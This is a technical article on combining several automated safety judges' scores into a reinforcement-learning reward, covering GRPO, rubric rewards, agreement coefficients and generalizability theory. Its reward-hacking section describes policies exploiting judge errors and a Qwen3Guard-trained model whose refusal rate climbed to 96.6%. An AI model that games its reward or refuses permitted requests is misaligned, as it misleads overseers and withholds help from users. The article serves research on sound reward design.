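# Reliability and disagreement among automated safety judges whose scores form a reinforcement learning reward

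## How several judges' scores become one reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses, each response is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an exact test, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running the code. Safety can rarely be tested this way, and people cannot read every response in a training run, so developers leave much of the scoring to automated judges. A judge is any automated scorer of responses, such as a safety classifier, a rule check or a language model with grading instructions. The literature also calls it a verifier or a grader.

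Several judges that score the same responses form a panel. The training algorithm needs one number per response, so a rule must combine the panel's scores into a single reward. That reward determines which behaviour the model will show more often, so an error in it can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

### From a prompt to an update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. For each prompt, the model being trained, called the policy, generates 16 responses, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A judge (here OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) scores each response, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy before the next round. The prompts came from medicine and science, but safety training can follow the same steps. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that use software tools and sampled eight attempts at each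 task.

In an invented example, three judges score four sampled responses to one prompt. Each judge scores every response once, from 0 to 10, where higher means safer. A response's combined reward is the unweighted average of its three scores.

| Response | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Combined reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | +2 | +1.07 |
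| 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 | +1 | +0.53 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −3 | −1.60 |

The last two columns follow from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and compares each response with the others drawn for the same prompt. If a group of $G$ responses has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

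$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. The numerator is called the group-centred score. In the example the group mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so response 1 has an advantage of 2/1.87, or 1.07.

Implementations differ slightly. *OR Else* (2026) describes a version with a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are nearly equal, and notes that the estimate also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, would lower response 1's advantage to 0.93.

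Every token in a response (a word or a piece of one) receives that response's advantage. A positive advantage pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative one pushes it down. In the form that DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the policy maximises the average, over prompts and their groups, of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

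Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it has moved far enough in the favoured direction. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question for this model and 64 for the earlier one.

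The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, because the rewards then barely vary and the divisor is small. A small difference between rewards can then have a large effect on the update, whether that difference comes from the responses or from a judge's error.

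GRPO is common when a list of criteria supplies the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates 19 methods, of which eight train with GRPO and one with an extension of it.

### Kinds of safety judge

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. For the safety judge in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Public classifiers include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue that such models make poor rewards because a verdict alone, or a probability close to 0 or 1, hardly distinguishes a borderline violation from a serious one. They add that what counts as safe varies with culture, law and the organisation that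 deploys the model, while many classifiers have one fixed policy built in.

Such classifiers can sometimes serve as rewards in training, contrary to their conclusion. Loye and colleagues used a classifier's binary verdict as the main reward for Qwen3-8B, and the model's average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 26.0%. But the same reward caused another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to stop making usable tool calls.

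A rule check applies a fixed test. Loye and colleagues tried a rule-based reward for comparison. Under it, a completed answer to a harmful prompt earns 1 if the model refuses and calls no tool, and 0 otherwise. A completed answer to a benign prompt earns 1 if the model calls any tool, even the wrong one. Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they don't cover anything their designers did not write down.

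The remaining option is to prompt a general language model to grade. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the policy itself as the judge, with a separate prompt for each of ten areas of harm, such as self-harm or hate speech. The score comes from the probabilities the policy assigns to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe", without any written verdict.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits a safety policy into yes/no propositions, for example that a response criticises the user's moral values. The researchers had observed that language models classify such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Measured against labels the researchers assigned by hand, average accuracy ranged from 43.8% for the smallest grading model, worse than a coin toss, to 93.6%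 for the largest.

Real systems mix these types of judge. The rubric in *RUBAS* uses programmatic checks for almost everything and a language model only to decide whether a response is a refusal. On Qwen3-8B, this rubric reduced average risk to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for the simpler rule and 26.0% for the classifier. On the larger Qwen3-14B, its lead over the rule was less than two percentage points. The rubric also scores helpfulness and the details of tool use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of judge.

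### From a rubric to a number

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often written for one particular prompt. In the simplest version, which Gunjal and colleagues use, the judge answers yes (1) or no (0) for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of yes answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a form that also allows negative weights, for properties that a response should not have. With $w_k$ as the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ as the judge's answer, the reward is

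$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The rubric gives weight 5 to "contains no recipe for producing a toxic gas", weight 3 to "names the dangerous combinations" and weight −2 to "lectures the user". A response that contains no recipe, names no dangerous combinations and lectures the user earns 5 out of 10 points, a reward of 0.5. Without the lecture, it would earn 7 points, a reward of 0.7.

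The judge can also weigh the criteria itself, reading the whole rubric and returning one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. In their medical and scientific tests, it did better overall than fixed weights, which they found brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret.

So far, one judge has answered several questions. In a panel, each judge gives the same response a complete score, and those scores must also be combined into one. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that summing or averaging raw scores is still the default for combining criteria. The obvious rule for a panel is also to average the judges' scores, as in the table above.

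Some systems use other rules when the scores measure different things. Mu and colleagues add their safety score to a separate helpfulness score. For GPT-5, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A response with a safety score of 0 then gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, whereas with addition, enough helpfulness can make up for a poor safety score unless the weights prevent it.

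### Reward hacking

Whatever rule combines the scores, the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call it a proxy for the true objective, which nobody can observe directly. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing what its designers meant it to measure. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually goes with better responses. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the judge's training data hardly covered, and superficial features can dominate the scores of those outputs.

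*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward from Alibaba's safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The reward was 1 when the classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm was related to GRPO, in which a group of responses with equal rewards gives the policy nothing to learn from, so the developers first discarded every prompt whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe. In the model's mode without visible reasoning, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

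A refusal is a safe response, so the classifier may have labelled every response correctly. The problem was that the reward as a whole gave no credit for helpfulness. WildGuard, a classifier not used in training, rated 100% of responses safe, and a large language model judge rated 99.7% safe, so adding more safety judges of the same sort would not have exposed the problem. A second reward, which scored helpfulness and penalised both unsafe answers and refusals, reduced the refusal rate to 5.3%, with a WildGuard safety rate of 98.1%.

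### What an array of scores leaves open

Each score behind a combined reward has four labels: the prompt, the response, the judge, and the run. A run is one of several repeated calls to the same judge with the same input. Runs are labeled because a language model can return different scores for identical text. The table above covers one prompt and one run, so its twelve scores form a grid of responses and judges.

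A judge's results can differ considerably between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines the language model judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but altered the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. Arena-Hard does not test safety, but this difference matters for training because GRPO compares responses prompt by prompt. It does not use the benchmark-wide average, in which the changes largely cancel.

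In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from repetition alone. If one answer got a single score of 8 and another got a single score of 9, the difference was therefore not reliable evidence that the second answer was better.

The first of three questions about such an array is whether the judges agree. In the example, all of them rank response 1 above response 2 and response 2 above response 4, but they disagree about response 3. Judge A ranks it first, judge B ranks it third, and judge C ties it with response 1.

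Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of measurement, addresses whether other judges, equally acceptable to the developer, would have given the same ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to scores from language models. Three judges are a small sample of those a developer might have chosen, and changing the judge changes the trained model, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in medicine and science in *Judging the Judges*.

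Checking whether the ranking is right requires evidence of true quality from outside the panel, such as labels from human experts. Agreement among the judges is not enough, because they can share a mistake.

Response 3 has scores of 9, 3 and 9. Judge B gives the lowest score to every response, but here it is six points below the other two judges, compared with at most four on the other responses. The average of 7 is above the group mean, so GRPO would make responses like this one more likely. If the reward were the lowest of the three scores, the four rewards would be 7, 5, 3 and 1, and GRPO would make such responses less likely, because 3 is below the mean of 4. If the reward were the middle score, response 3 would have the highest reward in the group. The developer could also leave the response out of the update, run judge B again or ask a person to read it. Judge B may have found a real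 danger that the other two judges missed, made an error or applied a different definition of "safe", and the twelve scores are consistent with all three explanations.

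## What agreement statistics measure

An agreement statistic summarises how closely judges agree on the same responses. The simplest is the share of responses on which two judges give the same verdict. Most others subtract the agreement that chance would produce, and they differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. For the same set of verdicts, that choice can move the result from nearly 1 to below 0.

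### Two judges who pass or flag

Suppose two judges each label the same $N$ responses as safe or unsafe. Each pair of verdicts falls into one of four cells.

| | Second judge passes | Second judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge passes** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **First judge flags** | $c$ | $d$ |

Percent agreement, $p_o = (a+d)/N$, does not correct for agreement by chance. Two judges who each flag 10% of responses at random will agree on 82% of them, because both will usually pass the same response.

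Cohen's kappa, from Jacob Cohen's *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of responses that the two judges flag. The chance term $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own flag rate but flagged responses at random. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree at the rate $p_e$, and negative when they agree less often.

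The phi correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of verdicts, with a pass coded as 0 and a flag as 1:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Phi, like kappa, is 0 when the judges' flags are unrelated. The two statistics are equal if the judges flag equally often. Otherwise phi is further from zero (unless both are zero), because a difference in flag rates shrinks phi less than kappa. Phi is undefined if either judge gives every response the same label.

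Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but a different chance term:

$$p_e = 2\bar f(1-\bar f),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the two flag rates. Gwet assumes that judges guess only on the cases they cannot classify, and that a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their frequency from how evenly the labels are spread, as $4\bar f(1-\bar f)$. This is 1 when the judges flag half of the responses and close to 0 when they flag almost none. Half of it is the chance term.

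### When one label is rare

Most responses from a reasonably safe model are safe, so "unsafe" is usually the rare label. The table compares two invented sets of 1,000 responses. The judges disagree on 30 responses in each set.

| | Mostly passed | Half flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 970 | 485 |
| Only the first flags | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second flags | 15 | 15 |
| Both judges flag | 0 | 485 |
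| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Phi | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on the unsafe class | 0% | 97% |

In the first set, each judge flags 1.5% of the responses. Kappa's chance term is therefore $0.985^2 + 0.015^2 = 0.9705$, slightly more than the observed agreement of 0.97, so kappa is just below zero. AC1's chance term is $2 \times 0.015 \times 0.985$, or about 0.03, so AC1 stays close to the percent agreement.

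The last row is $2d/(2d+b+c)$, the share of the judges' flags that the other judge matches. In the first set it is zero, because the judges never flag the same response. If a developer averaged their verdicts into a reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, all 30 flagged responses would get 0.5 and no response would get 0.

Statisticians have argued for decades over which coefficient is right in such cases. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called the pattern a paradox. Gwet gives an example with 125 cases, in which two raters both answer "+" 118 times and never both answer "−". They agree on 94% of cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this result counterintuitive and designed AC1 to avoid it. For a safety reward, though, the low value is informative, because the 970 joint passes that make AC1 high don't show whether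 the judges can recognise the same unsafe response.

Kappa has a different drawback, because it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe responses as well as on the judges. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses, and who make their errors independently, agree on 90.5% of responses whatever the mix. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.81 when half of the responses are unsafe and 0.14 when 1% are. At 1%, only about one in six of each judge's flags is correct, because false alarms on the many safe responses outnumber correct detections. Agreement on the unsafe class also falls, from about 90% to 19%.

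Kappa can fall during training simply because the model is producing fewer unsafe responses. A developer who sees only kappa cannot distinguish this from the judges becoming less reliable. The four counts used to calculate kappa are more useful: the responses that both judges flagged, neither flagged, only the first flagged, and only the second flagged. Agreement on the unsafe class should always be reported separately. When flags are rare, that figure may be based on a few dozen responses. A sample with extra suspected violations gives a more precise estimate, though its kappa will not match the one for ordinary training data.

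### Larger panels and graded scores

Fleiss's kappa extends the comparison to any number of judges. For each response, it takes the share of judge pairs that agree, and $p_o$ is the average of those shares. The chance term is

$$p_e = \sum_c p_c^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of all verdicts, from all judges together, that fall in category $c$. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Chance here means that every judge draws labels from one common pool, whereas Cohen's version gives each judge its own flag rate.

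If a score below 5 counts as a flag in the example with four responses and three judges, judge A flags response 4, judge B flags responses 3 and 4, and judge C flags nothing. All three pairs of judges agree on responses 1 and 2, but only one pair agrees on each of responses 3 and 4, so $p_o$ is 0.67. A quarter of the verdicts are flags, so $p_e$ is 0.625. Fleiss's kappa is therefore 0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

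$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same response, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between verdicts paired without regard to the response. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1, and for numerical scores, the disagreement is the squared difference. Alpha uses whatever pairs of verdicts exist, so it can be computed even if some judges skipped some responses. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) has an example with four observers, twelve items and seven missing values. Alpha is 0.74 when the values are treated as categories and 0.85 when they are treated as numerical scores, because most mismatches are between neighbouring values. With squared differences, alpha for the three judges' raw scores is 0.37.

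The intraclass correlation also takes numerical scores. It has no model of random labelling, and instead compares the differences between responses with the differences between judges who scored the same response. With $n$ responses and $k$ judges, the two common forms for a single judge's score are

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E},$$

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_J - MS_E)}.$$

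$MS_R$ is $k$ times the variance of the responses' mean scores, and $MS_J$ is $n$ times the variance of the judges' mean scores. $MS_E$ measures the variation left over once both sets of means are removed. In the example they are 14, 13 and 1.67, so the consistency form is 0.71 and the absolute-agreement form is 0.48. (Four responses are far too few for a real estimate.)

The gap between the two forms comes from severity, a judge's constant tendency to score higher or lower than the others. Judge B's average is 4, while judge C's is 7.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, explains that such a difference affects the level of a score but does not change the ranking. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if the reward is a plain average of the judges' scores, a constant shift by one judge cancels out and the consistency form is the relevant one. The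 absolute form matters when the developer applies a fixed threshold, such as rejecting every response below 5. Fleiss's kappa was so low above because the threshold turned differences in severity into different verdicts.

| Coefficient | Data | Question about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels from two judges | How often would replacing one judge with the other change the verdict? |
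| Cohen's kappa | Labels from two judges | Do the judges pick out the same responses more often than their flag rates alone would produce? |
| Phi | Pass/flag labels from two judges | How well does one judge's flag predict the other's? |
| AC1 | Labels from two or more judges | How often do the judges agree, after an allowance for guessing that shrinks when one label is rare? |
| Fleiss's kappa | Labels from a panel of any size | Are the panel's judges interchangeable when they assign labels? |
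| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ranks or scores, with gaps allowed | Are they interchangeable when scores are graded or incomplete? |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores | Would another judge place the responses in the same order, with similar gaps? |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores | Would another judge give a response the same score? |

### Measured agreement among safety judges

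*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) studied how giving a language model documents to consult affects its safety. Five open models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions, ranging from no documents to a set containing a Wikipedia article with the harmful answer. Three classifiers judged each response: Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

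Cohen's kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Overall, Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of responses and WildGuard flagged 19.6%. If these rates and the kappa come from the same responses, the two judges agreed on about 90% of responses, but only about 72% of their flags were matched by the other judge. For the pairs with ShieldGemma, the same calculation gives roughly 85% agreement, with 55% to 57% of flags matched.

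The benchmark's four-way Fleiss's kappa is 0.56. The fourth rating appears to be Claude Opus 4.7's label for whether the response answered the harmful question accurately. Accuracy and harm are related but different, so 0.56 is not a pure measure of agreement about safety.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's harm ratings with the verdicts of two human experts. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the harm in 100 simulated dialogues between a client and an AI counsellor. A severity of 2 or more out of 5 counted as harmful. The experts judged the dialogues without seeing the model's verdicts, and the researchers left out dialogues on which an expert was neutral.

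| Reference | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of harmful dialogues the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 86.8% | 0.33 | 91.5% |
| Expert B | 80.0% | 0.39 | 94.0% |
| Harmful only if both experts said so | 77.9% | 0.34 | 95.2% |

The judge agreed more often with expert A, but kappa was higher with expert B. Counts reconstructed from the published figures explain the difference. Expert A considered only 9 of 91 dialogues harmless, while expert B considered 23 of 90 harmless. With fewer harmless dialogues, expert A and the judge would match more often by chance, which lowers kappa. AC1 is higher for expert A, at 0.84 compared with 0.71 for expert B.

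In this sample the rare label was "harmless", because the dialogues came from a system that searches for harm. Expert A labelled 9 dialogues harmless, and the judge called 5 of them harmful, which the 86.8% agreement does not show. Used as a reward, the judge would have penalised more than half of the replies that this expert found acceptable, although nine dialogues are too few to estimate that rate well.

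Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini with a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two agreed on between 41% and 62% of the counsellor's turns, depending on which of eight models played the counsellor. The researchers tested these figures against a chance level of 50%, which is correct only if at least one judge flags exactly half of the turns. If one judge flagged 90% and the other 30%, chance agreement would be 34%, lower than any of the reported figures. It would rise to 82%, well above all of them, if both judges flagged 90%. Without the flag rates, the percentages don't show whether the judges agreed more often than they would by chance.

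Percent agreement and kappa can also differ because they cover different cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 language model judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the whole gap to chance, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (first response better, second response better, or tie). But 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.78. More likely, their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa includes them.

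### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement on nearly every response establishes the judges' accuracy only if they would rarely agree when they were wrong.

Gwet's analysis shows what this premise involves. If each judge is right with probability $q$ on safe and unsafe responses alike, and the judges' errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If two judges giving pass/fail verdicts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, 97% agreement implies that each is right either 98.5% or 1.5% of the time. The second figure can be ruled out by assuming only that the judges do better than chance. The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. If both judges pass any response that opens with a safety warning, for example, they will both wrongly pass every dangerous recipe that opens with one, and these shared errors will count as agreement.

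Unless the judges' errors are independent, their agreement rate can only set an upper limit on their accuracy. If there is a correct answer about whether a response is safe, one of two judges who disagree must be wrong. Disagreement on 3% of responses therefore means an average error rate of at least 1.5%. The agreement rate sets no lower limit on accuracy. In the first set of 1,000 responses above, the 970 that both judges passed might include no unsafe responses or several hundred.

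Indira Saravanan and Fraser found signs of such errors when they read some of the responses themselves. They thought the safety judges had probably been wrong not to flag some accurate answers to harmful questions, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes.

Repeated runs of a single judge are an extreme case, since they are likely to repeat the same error. Norman and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with itself when asked to compare the same pairs of responses again. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have favored the first response half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points. On JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness, its kappa was only 0.29. A judge that scores one response at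 a time can't have position bias of this kind, but it can repeat other errors just as reliably.

More elaborate coefficients make similar assumptions. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) uses McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in repeated judgments reflects a common underlying value. Omega assumes that errors in different repetitions are independent and that all the judgments measure the same thing. Gwet's justification for AC1 goes further and assumes that every verdict that is not a guess is correct, so anyone who cites a high AC1 as evidence of accuracy is assuming much of the conclusion.

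*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats a judge's accuracy against reference labels, its biases, and the correlation between judges' errors as three separate properties rather than giving a single reliability score. Measuring accuracy and error correlation requires an outside check, such as human labels.

### Where the disagreement comes from

A single agreement coefficient does not show why judges disagree. Judges can differ because one is stricter, because they rank the responses differently, or because their verdicts change from run to run. Developers need to know which cause is present because each calls for a different remedy.

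Suppose two judges assess 100 responses. They both pass 35, both flag 35, and each flags 15 that the other passes. Agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.40. The judges may consistently disagree about 30 responses. Or they may agree on 40 clear cases and each choose a verdict at random, with equal odds, on the other 60, which would produce the same four counts on average. Running the judges again would distinguish the two cases. No verdict would change in the first, while each judge would change about 30 verdicts in the second. Averaging over several runs would help only in the second case.

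Suppose instead that the first judge flags all 30 disputed responses and the second flags none. Agreement is still 70%, and Fleiss's kappa is still 0.40. A difference in strictness could account for every disagreement, since the first judge flags everything the second does, plus 30 more responses. Cohen's kappa rises to 0.45 and phi to 0.54, because the unequal flag rates lower the agreement expected by chance. The first judge now flags 65 responses and the second 35, but a developer who compared only Cohen's kappa and phi might conclude that the judges had become more alike.

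Differences in strictness can also depend on the topic. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard had fairly similar overall flag rates of 14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6%. On questions about fraud and scams, however, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses, compared with 14.8% and 16.2% for the other two. On chemical weapons it flagged 33.0%, compared with 15.8% and 19.0%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so some of this may reflect what Google designed it to detect. A kappa of 0.47 or 0.48 does not reveal this pattern, and adjusting ShieldGemma's overall strictness would not remove it.

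Comparing the two intraclass correlations isolates constant differences in severity between judges, and these differences are why the correlations differ in the example with three judges. $MS_E$ still combines differences in ranking with noise between runs, and no coefficient can separate the two with only one run per judge.

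## Splitting the variation in scores by source

Generalizability theory is a method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources, such as differences between responses, differences between judges and chance differences between runs. A developer can use the size of each part to predict how reliable a reward would be with more or fewer judges or with repeated runs. The theory comes from educational testing, where several raters often mark the same essays. Its defining text is *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam. Two standard guides are a short primer by Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb (1991) and Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

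The older approach, classical test theory, treats each score as a true score plus a single error term. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) explains that generalizability theory replaces the true score with a universe score and divides the error into several parts. It uses the arithmetic of analysis of variance but not significance tests, because the aim is to estimate the size of each part.

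### Objects, facets and designs

The object of measurement is whatever the scores should tell apart, which is usually a person in education and is a response for a safety reward. A facet is a set of conditions that could have been different, such as the judges or the runs. The developer has to decide which judges and runs would be acceptable. A response's universe score is the average score it would get across all acceptable judges and runs. This average may differ from the response's true safety, because all the acceptable judges might make the same mistake.

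The calculations below treat judges A, B and C as a random sample from a large set of acceptable judges. Brennan concedes that such sampling seldom actually happens, but considers it a useful idealisation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that a judge with reworded instructions belongs in the set only if the rubric stays the same. A rewording that adds a criterion produces a different instrument.

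Responses and judges are crossed when every judge scores every response. Responses are nested in prompts because each response answers only one prompt. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example with the same structure, in which a team of raters evaluated teachers on tasks unique to each teacher. The tasks correspond to responses and the teachers to prompts.

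In a generalizability study, or G-study, the developer collects scores and estimates how much of their variance comes from each source. In a decision study, or D-study, the developer then uses those estimates, without collecting new scores, to predict the reliability of another design, such as five judges with one run each.

### A model for the scores of a panel

Suppose every judge scores every response several times. The score that judge $j$ gives to response $i$ to prompt $p$ on run $r$ is

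$$X_{pijr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_{i:p} + \nu_j + \nu_{pj} + \nu_{ij:p} + \nu_{r:ijp}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and each $\nu$ is a deviation from it with a mean of zero. A colon means "nested in". Runs are nested in each combination of response and judge, because judge A's first run has no particular connection with judge B's first run. The deviations are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single score is the sum of six variance components.

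| Component | Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2_p$ | Prompts | Responses to some prompts are safer on average |
| $\sigma^2_{i:p}$ | Responses to the same prompt | One response refuses and another gives a dangerous recipe |
| $\sigma^2_j$ | Severity | One judge gives lower scores to everything |
| $\sigma^2_{pj}$ | Prompt-by-judge interaction | One judge is unusually strict about chemical weapons |
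| $\sigma^2_{ij:p}$ | Response-by-judge interaction | Two judges rank the responses to a prompt differently |
| $\sigma^2_{r:ijp}$ | Runs | A judge scores the same text 8 and then 6 |

For an algorithm such as GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, the variance of the universe scores is $\sigma^2_{i:p}$. This is the signal. The error depends on how the developer uses the scores. If only the differences between responses to a prompt matter, and the reward is the average over $n_j$ judges with $n_r$ runs each, the relative error variance is

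$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{ij:p}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:ijp}}{n_j n_r}.$$

If the level of the score matters, as it does with a fixed threshold, a strict panel also causes errors. The absolute error variance is therefore larger:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_{pj}}{n_j}.$$

A reliability coefficient is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and error variances. The relative coefficient uses $\sigma^2_\delta$ and the absolute coefficient uses $\sigma^2_\Delta$:

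$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{i:p}}{\sigma^2_{i:p} + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{i:p}}{\sigma^2_{i:p} + \sigma^2_\Delta}.$$

Both coefficients lie between 0 and 1. According to Brennan, the relative coefficient is approximately the expected correlation between the average scores of two panels of the same size, each drawn at random from the acceptable judges.

More runs reduce only the last term of the relative error, while more judges reduce every term in both formulas.

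### The example, worked by hand

The example with four responses and three judges has one prompt and one run, so the model reduces to responses, judges, and a residual that contains everything else. The responses' means are 8, 6, 7 and 3, the judges' means are 6.5, 4 and 7.5, and the overall mean is 6.

The sum of squares for responses adds up the squared distances of the response means from 6 and multiplies by the three judges:

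$$3 \times (2^2 + 0^2 + 1^2 + 3^2) = 42.$$

For judges, the multiplier is the number of responses:

$$4 \times (0.5^2 + 2^2 + 1.5^2) = 26.$$

The squared distances of all twelve scores from 6 add up to 78, which leaves $78 - 42 - 26 = 10$ for the residual. Judge B's score for response 3 accounts for 4 of those 10. The response's mean is one point above the overall mean and judge B's mean is two points below it, so with no residual judge B would have given $6 + 1 - 2 = 5$ instead of 3.

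Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives its mean square. The degrees of freedom for responses are the number of responses minus one, those for judges are the number of judges minus one, and those for the residual are the product of these two figures. The mean squares for responses and judges also contain residual variance, so estimating their variance components requires subtracting it first.

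| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 42 | 3 | 14 | (14 − 1.67) / 3 = 4.11 | 48% |
| Judges (severity) | 26 | 2 | 13 | (13 − 1.67) / 4 = 2.83 | 33% |
| Interaction plus run noise | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 19% |

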